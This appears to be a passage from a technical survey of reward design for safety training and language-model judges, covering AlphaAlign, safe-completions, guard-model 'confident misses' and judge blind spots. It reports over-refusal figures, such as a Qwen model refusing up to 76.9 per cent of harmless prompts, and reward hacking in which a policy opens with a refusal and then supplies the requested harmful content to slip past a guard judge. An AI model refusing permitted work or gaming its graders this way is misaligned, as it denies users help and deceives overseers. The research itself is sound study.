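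The second reward penalises refusals even of harmful requests, so the policy learned to reply in other ways. The two judges agreed almost completely about the guard-only model, whose refusals are easy to classify, but differed by 11.6 points about the model trained with the second reward. Measured safety depends much more on the choice of judge once a policy stops refusing.

### A second reward for harmless requests

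A more common remedy is to mix harmless prompts into the training set and reward the policy for helping with them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes TARS, which uses a safety reward on harmful prompts and a general preference model on harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than using a single preference reward for all prompts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, need only a label for each prompt, harmful or harmless, and a program that recognises refusals. Let f be 1 if the output has the required format and v be 1 if the answer is a refusal. With positive weights a and b, the safety reward is

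r = a × f + b × v for a harmful prompt

r = a × f − b × v for a harmless prompt

On harmless prompts, answers that don't refuse can receive an additional reward of max(z, 0), where z is the answer's helpfulness score, normalised within its group as in GRPO. The floor at zero prevents a low helpfulness score from reducing an answer's reward. Without it, and with b set to 1, an answer with z = −1.5 would receive less than a refusal.

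Zhang and colleagues trained three models with PPO for fewer than 200 steps. They tested over-refusal on CoCoNot, whose harmless questions resemble ones a model should refuse. The table compares AlphaAlign with ordinary refusal training and with Circuit Breaker, a method that interrupts harmful output by altering the model's internal representations.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
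| Successful attacks, original → AlphaAlign | 31.6% → 6.4% | 14.0% → 2.4% | 27.1% → 0.3% |
| CoCoNot accuracy, original | 88.9% | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| CoCoNot accuracy, refusal training | 86.5% | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| CoCoNot accuracy, Circuit Breaker | 87.3% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| CoCoNot accuracy, AlphaAlign | 91.3% | 91.3% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign reduced over-refusal in the two smaller models, but the largest went from refusing about 4 per cent of the harmless questions to about 7 per cent. Circuit Breaker led to less over-refusal than AlphaAlign in Llama and the larger Qwen model. AlphaAlign also lowered Llama's score on grade-school mathematics by 8.3 points, although both Qwen models improved.

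The refusal detector is a simple string match, which can work because the prompt template specifies the sentence the model should use when it refuses. The attack figures also rely partly on this detector, since Zhang and colleagues applied it first and Llama Guard 3 second. If an answer opened with the expected sentence and then gave dangerous help, both the reward and the evaluation might fail to detect it. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in guard models.

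The harmless-prompt term also needs a suitable weight. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that process images as well as text, reports that its models swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance when the safety and over-refusal weights were about equal.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, attribute over-refusal partly to reasoning that merely confirms a decision to refuse. A model that considers both the harmful and the harmless readings of an ambiguous request should, they argue, be better at telling them apart. On harmful prompts they therefore reward harmful content in the reasoning and safe content in the answer:

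reasoning reward = min(highest harm score of the reasoning, 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − highest harm score of the answer

Both scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, and the maximum is taken across its harm categories. The limit of 0.3 removes any incentive for more extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a GPT-5-mini score for whether the answer refuses.

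Kim and Kumar first gave every token the sum of the two rewards. Answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. When they then updated the model only on responses whose answers scored below the maximum for safety, the reasoning became less harmful instead. In the version that worked, GRPO calculates one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens, so neither part gets credit for the other.

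The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests. A model trained with the same harmless-prompt reward, but with a safety reward based only on the answer, scored 0.892, and the much larger TARS-7B scored 0.909. To reduce the effect of unstable training, Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs for SEAR and for the comparison models they trained themselves.

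The combined measure is lenient towards over-refusal because it is a quadratic mean:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

A perfectly safe model that complies with 70 per cent of harmless requests scores 0.863, while a model with 85 per cent on both safety and compliance scores 0.850. A model that refuses everything scores 0.707. SEAR's higher score alone therefore doesn't show how much of its improvement came from fewer refusals.

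SEAR also produced safer answers than the comparison models when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on answer safety alone. But the method is designed to make the reasoning more harmful, a drawback for developers who show reasoning to users.

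### Grading the output instead of the refusal

AlphaAlign's labels suit requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Many questions about biology or computer security are neither, because a general answer is useful and a detailed one could help an attacker. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which the company used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

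r = h × s

where s is the answer's compliance with the content policy and h is its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer.

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A complete set of instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a broad overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The reward therefore favours answering as far as the rules allow. But an answer with slightly too much detail might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, which would earn 0.63, more than the overview. Multiplication rules out gains from severe violations but can still favour mild ones, so the scale of the safety score matters.

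Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. In both comparisons, a language model graded the answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But those two models also differed in size, data and general ability, so the first comparison gives better evidence about the reward. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

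Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 per cent. These results make it unlikely that the automatic graders simply favoured whatever the reward scored highly.

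The gain in helpfulness is only indirect evidence about over-refusal. The automatic graders score helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete safe alternatives 3. The controlled pair differed most, by more than one point, on malicious requests, where a refusal may be correct and better wording accounts for much of the gain. On harmless requests, where over-refusal would occur, the improvement was small but statistically significant. The scores also cover only answers that the grader considered safe, so the two models may have been scored on different prompts.

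### Detoxification in 2021

These methods all depend on the accuracy of an automatic score. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to such a score when developers try hard to reduce it. Their 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model predated current chatbots, and they tried three methods, none of which used reinforcement learning. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second generated up to four continuations and used a separate toxicity classifier to choose one. The third, PPLM, steered the model's internal activations away from text that a small classifier considered toxic.

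The researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5. Combining the strictest data filter with both other methods cut this share from 44 to 1 per cent for non-toxic prompts and from 87 to 8 per cent for toxic ones. The strictest filter removed 78 per cent of the training documents.

Human raters' average toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores. But after strong detoxification, the raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. When toxic text is rare, false alarms make up more of the high scores, as the earlier calibration example showed. A further fall in the score may then reflect the loss of harmless text.

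The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by or about marginalised groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models assigned lower probability to non-toxic tweets, though the drop was larger for toxic ones.

### Confident misses

In reinforcement learning, harmful answers that a classifier misses are more dangerous than false alarms, because the policy can learn to produce more of them. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial judge that writes no text and returns the probability of "yes" to a fixed question. The two questions are whether an answer helps to cause harm and whether it refuses the request.

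The judge, Jev, gives each answer a probability p of being harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee, Moon and colleagues counted a verdict as confident at 0.93 or above. This was the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers were at least 95 per cent accurate. A confident miss is a harmful answer for which p is about 0.07 or less. Systems that send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge do not check these answers again.

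Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2 per cent) from WildGuard's test set and raised no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 missed 29 and WildGuard missed 33 when the researchers set all three judges to mark the same share of answers as uncertain. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3 of them. A second guard model therefore catches fewer of the first one's misses than its accuracy suggests.

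Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9 per cent of harmful answers, but it left 63 per cent of all answers for the stronger judge. A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses at the original threshold. Rescoring all 4,324 test items with that version cost $0.14, so a developer can afford to repeat this check after an update.

### Share and amount during training

Lee, Moon and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each run had 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step and a KL weight of 0.001 in the main setting. It changed only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Harmful prompts made up 40 per cent of the training pool, and borderline and general prompts made up 30 per cent each. On harmful prompts, the main rewards were

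probability reward: r = 1 − p(harm)

binary reward: r = 1 if p(harm) < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

On all other prompts, the reward was 1 − p(refusal). One variant of the probability reward replaced this with h/4 − p(refusal), where h is Jev's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. Other variants used WildGuard instead of Jev or sent some or all answers to harmful prompts to GPT-4o-mini.

To see whether policies were exploiting the confident misses, the researchers used Qwen3Guard to label harmful answers independently of the reward. They calculated two measures:

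share = confident misses / all harmful answers

amount = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 150 | 30 |
| Confident misses | 15 | 6 |
| Share | 10% | 20% |
| Amount | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Here the share doubles because training reduces the harm the judge misses more slowly than the harm it detects. The policy is still safer, since it gives fewer harmful answers of both kinds. If it gave more harmful answers that the judge passes, that would be reward hacking.

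All 11 runs with Jev's probability reward, including those with the helpfulness term, followed the safer pattern. The amount fell in every run between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, and seven of the declines were statistically significant. In one Llama run, the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent while the share rose from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent.

With the binary reward, the amount rose significantly in both Llama runs, from 2.41 to 3.93 per cent and from 2.00 to 3.74 per cent. The judge was the same, so changing the form of the reward was enough to reverse the result. Qwen had no binary run. In a later breakdown, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and the change on those prompts was not significant under a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b.

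GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, each with a harm probability of 0.001, and one subtly harmful answer with a harm probability of 0.05. The binary reward gives all eight answers 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. The probability reward gives the harmful answer 0.95 and the refusals 0.999, so GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of about −2.5. If another answer in the group is openly harmful and scores 0, the binary reward reinforces the subtly harmful answer as strongly as a refusal.

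GRPO usefully magnifies small differences on harmful prompts, so giving every low harm score the full reward may suit ordinary prompts better than harmful ones. Consistent with this, 92 per cent of Llama's groups on harmful prompts had eight identical rewards with the binary reward, compared with 70 to 75 per cent with the probability reward.

The probability reward was less reliable with WildGuard as the judge. The share of answers that WildGuard confidently passed but gpt-oss-120b labelled harmful rose in both runs, and the rise in one, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, was significant. Most of the answers that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Feng and colleagues had demonstrated this shortcut by editing answers, and here a policy appears to have learned it in training. Qwen3Guard showed no rise because it labelled only 18 of 310 such answers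 unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only reference would have missed the problem. No person checked these answers, so the evidence rests on gpt-oss-120b's labels.

### The human audit

Two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward with a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 answers that Jev confidently rated safe but Qwen3Guard rated unsafe or controversial. Of these, 13.3 per cent were harmful by the final human label, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.0 to 23.3 per cent. Among answers that both judges rated safe, an estimated 0.1 per cent were harmful.

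Lee, Moon and colleagues conclude that their reference judges overstated confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The audit covered only the end of training, so it cannot show that confident misses fell during training. It also left out the binary and WildGuard runs, where confident misses seemed to rise.

The human labels were also uncertain, because the two annotators had low agreement (a kappa of 0.21) and never both labelled the same confident miss harmful. The final labels identified ten confident misses. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged the same one. A stronger judge may therefore add little protection against these errors, but ten disputed answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

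### Attack success and over-refusal

The researchers also tested the trained models on 300 requests for harmful content from HarmBench, using the benchmark's own classifier to detect successful attacks. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal with 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions. Each pair of figures gives the results of two runs.

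| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.287 | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, probability | 0.040 / 0.153 | 25.6% / 15.7% | 23% / 34% |
| Llama, binary | 0.163 / 0.167 | 9.0% / 24.0% | 28% / 34% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 0.017 / 0.033 | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59% / 53% |
| Llama, WildGuard probability | 0.040 / 0.063 | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40% / 45% |
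| Qwen, original | 0.240 | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, probability | 0.053 / 0.047 | 47.8% / 76.9% | 17% / 20% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 0.027 / 0.117 | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44% / 47% |

Llama did best with the probability reward and the helpfulness term together. This combination cut attack success from 0.287 to at most 0.033 at the end of training and improved ordinary answers. The binary and WildGuard rewards also lowered attack success, so someone looking only at the benchmark would not have seen the rise in confident misses.

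Each reward had only two runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Results also varied within a run. In one of the two best Llama runs, attack success fell from 0.110 at step 200 to 0.017 at step 300, so the figure of 0.033 depends partly on when training stopped. Using larger models, training all the weights, or using another judge could give different results. Jev is available only as a paid service, so outside researchers cannot inspect the model that produces its scores.

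Over-refusal remained a problem even though 60 per cent of the training prompts carried a reward for not refusing. Qwen originally refused 17.9 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but 47.8 and 76.9 per cent after training on the probability reward. With the helpfulness term added, it refused 26.6 per cent in one run and 70.2 per cent in the other. The same two runs had refusal rates of only 10.4 and 24.4 per cent on XSTest's safe prompts, so a test with easier prompts would have shown much less of the over-refusal.

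## Language models as labellers

A readability formula or a toxicity classifier measures one thing, which its designers fixed in advance. A developer can change what an LM labeller measures by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, although the labeller may follow them badly.

### From a written question to a number

The oldest common format is a comparison. The prompt contains the user's request, two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a question such as "Which answer is more helpful?" A program reads the probabilities that the labeller assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them so they add up to 1. It then swaps the answers and runs the prompt again. Suppose answer X gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is the average, 0.65, and the gap of 0.3 is due to the order alone.

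A reward model trained on this label has the lowest loss when it scores X about 0.62 higher than the other answer, because σ(0.62) is 0.65. A simple vote for X would not have preserved that margin.

Comparisons can also supply the reward directly. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, compare every pair of answers in a GRPO group and use the win rate:

reward = comparisons won / (answers in the group − 1)

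An answer that beats five of the seven others gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so the labeller needs 56 calls to see each pair in both orders. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

In a second format, the labeller grades the answer from 0 to 10, and the program divides the grade by 10 to get the reward. The program can use either the grade the labeller writes or the average of all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is 0.71. Averaging can give different rewards to two answers that would both have received a written 7.

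A yes-or-no question needs only one token. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show a judge a trivia question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compute

P(Yes) = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

from the probabilities of the two words as the first token of the reply. If these are 0.72 and 0.08, P(Yes) is 0.9. A developer can use this number as the reward or accept every answer above some threshold.

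A rubric splits one broad question into several yes-or-no criteria with weights. Suppose a user has missed a dose of blood pressure medicine and asks what to do:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take the dose now, unless the next one is nearly due | 5 | Yes |
| Warns against taking two doses together | 4 | No |
| Suggests reading the leaflet or asking a pharmacist | 1 | Yes |
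| Advises stopping the medicine without asking a doctor | −5 | No |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use the standard formula:

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

This answer scores (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. If it also advised stopping the medicine, it would score 0.1, and an answer that gave only that advice would score −0.5.

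The wording of each criterion affects the score. In the study's default prompt, the judge may return "true" only if the answer satisfies every part of a criterion, but examples after "such as" are optional. "Mentions nausea, vomiting and constipation" is therefore much stricter than "mentions side effects such as nausea, vomiting and constipation".

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic brought this kind of labelling to wide attention with *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a written principle. The researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced two answers to each prompt, and a labeller chose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". The researchers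 trained a preference model on the labeller's probabilities and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Only the harmlessness labels were automatic, as people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

This work already showed some of the problems that came up later. When the labeller reasoned before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so the researchers had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Policies trained for too long gave harsh replies or added the same reassuring phrases to most of their replies.

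In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues compared training on automatic labels with training on human ones. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on automatic labels to those from the fine-tuned starting model in 71 per cent of comparisons, and preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the same baseline in 73 per cent. When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred each about half the time. Lee and colleagues also tried using the labeller's grade from 1 to 10 as the reward, without a reward model.

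Rubrics are now common for questions with no single correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues used them in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) to train policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives each criterion in a separate call, writes a short critique and then answers true or false.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use a labeller less directly. They train one model, the planner, to write reasoning that a second, unchanging model uses to solve a problem. For 6,000 mathematics and programming problems, a labeller rated sound reasoning and deliberately damaged versions of it on five points. These ratings trained a reward model, whose quality score enters the reward as

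r = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

where "uplift" is the change in the second model's success rate when it receives the reasoning. Fluent reasoning that makes no difference therefore gains nothing from the second term. With a quality of 0.9 and an uplift of 0.4, the term adds 0.18. But if the reasoning lowers the success rate by the same amount, the term subtracts 0.18 at a quality of 0.9 and only 0.04 at a quality of 0.2, so harmful reasoning costs more when it looks good.

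Qwen2.5-7B's average success on programming tests was 52.3 per cent when it was trained with a reward for success alone and 54.9 per cent with the full reward. In mathematics, the figures were 64.7 and 69.2 per cent. The full reward adds both the labeller's ratings and the measured uplift, so this comparison can't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Content that formulas miss

Inserting "not" into the earlier instruction about blood pressure medicine reversed the advice and slightly improved its readability score. A language-model judge can catch this error if its rubric includes "Tells the patient to keep taking the medicine when feeling better". It can also check whether a summary leaves out a drug or a proof skips a case. Word and syllable counts cannot detect these errors, and a classifier can detect them only if its developers collected suitable training examples.

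Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how well judges find good answers without training the policy. The policy wrote between 4 and 40 answers to each question, a judge used the rubric to choose the best one, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the choice. The chosen answers scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge chose from four, and 17.2 points higher when it chose from 40. The average quality of all the answers hardly changed, so the gain came from the selection.

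The judge and the stronger model both worked from rubrics, so the result depends on the rubrics listing what matters. Agreement with people is a more independent test, and by that test a general model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *FairJudge* that Qwen3-8B agreed with human annotators on 70.1 per cent of the answer pairs in one test set, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on 64.8 per cent. FairJudge, an eight-billion-parameter model that they trained for judging, agreed on 76.8 per cent.

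### Order, origin and style

Yang, Feng and colleagues report that existing judges can contradict themselves in two ways. A judge can change its verdict when the two answers swap places, and it can choose one answer in a comparison but give it the lower grade when grading each separately. Lee and colleagues measured the first problem in 2023 and found that the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position before and after the swap in 18 per cent of cases, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent.

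Order effects probably do less damage in training than these figures suggest, because a policy cannot control whether its answer comes first in the judge's prompt. If a program assigns the positions at random, order effects add only random error. Asking the judge in both orders turns many of the mistakes into ties.

A criterion's position in a rubric can affect the judge's verdict. To save calls, a developer can give the judge all the criteria at once instead of one at a time. When Zhang, Li and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct returned "true" more often at every position, but the increase was much larger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. If the rubrics always begin with factual accuracy, the judge will consistently be most lenient about accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B showed much smaller shifts.

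A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated their own answers more favourably than people did, while GPT-3.5 did not. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Yang, Feng and colleagues treated the source of an answer as an irrelevant cue, along with others such as length and format. They trained FairJudge on examples that vary these cues but keep the meaning the same.

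If a judge gave every answer from one policy the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out within a GRPO group. A bonus for the judge's own style would not cancel out when some answers in the group match that style more closely than others, so the policy could raise its reward by imitating the judge's phrasing.

In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) asked three OpenAI models to grade journal articles from their titles and abstracts, and averaged the grades. They correlated these averages with the readability of the abstracts, measured by Flesch-Kincaid grade level, and did the same with human grades of 500 articles in each field.

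| Field | Correlation with ChatGPT's grades | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |

The models gave higher grades to abstracts that were harder to read, and this link was much weaker for the human grades, which were Thelwall's own estimates. A larger comparison instead used the average official score of each article's department. Across 9,602 articles in clinical medicine, sentence length had a correlation of 0.266 with the models' grades and 0.039 with the departmental scores. Departmental averages hide differences between articles, which would weaken the second correlation on its own.

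Kousha and Thelwall did not test cause and effect, and difficult abstracts may differ in ways that the human grades did not capture. A causal test would need versions of the same abstract written at several reading levels. If the models reward complexity, training on their grades could lead a policy to write longer sentences and words.

### Tied and constant scores

A judge that gives every answer in a group the same score has no effect on a GRPO update, even when another reward component gives the answers different scores. For example, adding 0.8 to correctness scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 produces 0.8, 0.8, 1.8 and 1.8, which leaves the advantages unchanged. This happens whether the judge is too lenient, too strict or right that the answers are equally good.

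Partial ties also lose information. In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, six answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6 per cent) are tied. GRPO gives each of the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47, the next answer −0.28 and the last −2.56. The update therefore pushes hardest against the worst answer, and the tied rewards don't show which of the six was best.

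A short rubric of four equally weighted true-or-false criteria can produce only five different rewards, so at least two of any eight answers must tie. If the judge instead rates each criterion with a whole number from 0 to 10, 41 rewards are possible. The additional differences help only if they reflect quality, because GRPO magnifies meaningless differences just as strongly.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

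Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether more accurate verdicts lead to better policies. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with rubric rewards from either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained policies on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change to the judging procedure. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger language models.

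The first change replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings. They also led to better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons, though chance could explain that result. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings, but their finer distinctions between answers seem to have made up for the extra mistakes.

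The gains were mostly small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, but only from 0.321 to 0.326 on the medical test questions. Each trained policy was scored on two of the tests, so the 16 comparisons are not independent.

The order of the judge's output also affected training. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, mainly with the smaller judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it. Verdict-first judging was also the most accurate in five of eight settings, so accuracy and usefulness for training largely agreed here.

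They agreed again when the judge handled all the criteria in one call. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and groups with identical rewards became more common in all eight. The resulting policies were better in only six of 16 comparisons. Developers who choose a judge by accuracy alone may therefore overlook how finely its scores separate the policy's own answers.

### Blind spots that spread

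A judge's accuracy also doesn't show which answers it gets wrong. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 runs that trained one of two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Runs normally trained the policy using GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 others.

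The graders differed in what they had to go on:

- an answer key, which compared the policy's answer with a list of accepted ones
- five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the answer
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without the correct answer
- one of the open judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the correct answer in its prompt
- the policy's own majority vote, which accepted an answer if at least 20 of 32 samples taken before training had agreed on it
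- artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers placed by hand

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the open Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. A policy trained on its verdicts learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised each open judge's threshold until it accepted only 50 or 35 per cent of the untrained policy's answers.

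The next table shows results for policies trained on questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and works. The score is the training reward applied to the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other columns show how many capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, each policy named correctly before training but refused to name afterwards. None of these capitals appeared in the training questions.

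| Grader | Llama's score | Capitals refused, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the correct answer | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 82.9 | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% | 15% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% | 82% |

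Llama had named 187 of these capitals correctly before training. Its 750 training questions included 12 about former states that it answered correctly, and the strictest Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below its threshold of about 0.98 for accepting an answer.

GRPO then rewards refusal. Suppose six of eight responses give the correct answer, "Rome", which the judge rejects, and two say "I don't know". The refusals get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answers −0.58. Since the questions whose correct answers the judge rejects share an obvious feature, the policy can learn to refuse all questions of that kind.

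To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. It copied the Qwen judge's rejections, except that the researchers set the 12 verdicts on former states by hand. Llama refused to answer 5 per cent of the test questions about former states' capitals when the grader had accepted all 12 answers, and 90 per cent when it had rejected them. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the refusal rate was higher in every run with the 12 rejections than in any run without them. Across all PopQA test questions, the policies answered "I don't know" to only 8 per cent when the 12 answers were accepted and 6 per cent when they were rejected, so a developer who watched that figure would not have noticed the problem.

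In a stricter version, rejecting only four of the 12 answers raised Llama's refusals from 31 to 85 per cent and Qwen's from 15 to 41 per cent. In both versions, the policies still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with the strictest Qwen judge correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals they had refused to name. Training had mainly changed when the policies attempted an answer.

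#### Mistakes with and without a pattern

When a judge gave wrong verdicts on individual answers, little of the effect carried over to new questions. If it rewarded a wrong answer, the policy often memorised that answer for that question. Yue and Vance compared several kinds of mistake by dividing each kind's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions.

| Mistake by the grader | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
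|---|---|
| Rewarding arbitrary wrong answers, with no pattern | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that one judge in particular accepts | 9% |
| Rejecting the same right answers as a judge | 26% |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

These results closely fit the distinction between random and structured error. A grader's mistake spreads further when the policy can more easily recognise its pattern from the question or from its own answer. Length is an easy pattern to recognise. Graders that rewarded wrong answers of five or more words made answers to new questions longer in all 8 runs. This adds a controlled test to earlier evidence of length bias in reward models.

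Correct verdicts on single answers generalised just as little to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which sampled 32 answers to each question and refused the questions on which its answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.3 points above it. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

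#### A jury of five judges

An obvious remedy is to combine several judges. The researchers trained policies on the majority vote of all five open judges, again with thresholds that accepted 35 per cent of answers. This jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. After training, Qwen refused to name 85 per cent of the capitals it had named before, and Llama refused 95 per cent.

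A vote removes mistakes that the judges make independently, but these judges mostly made the same mistakes. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

#### How far the result reaches

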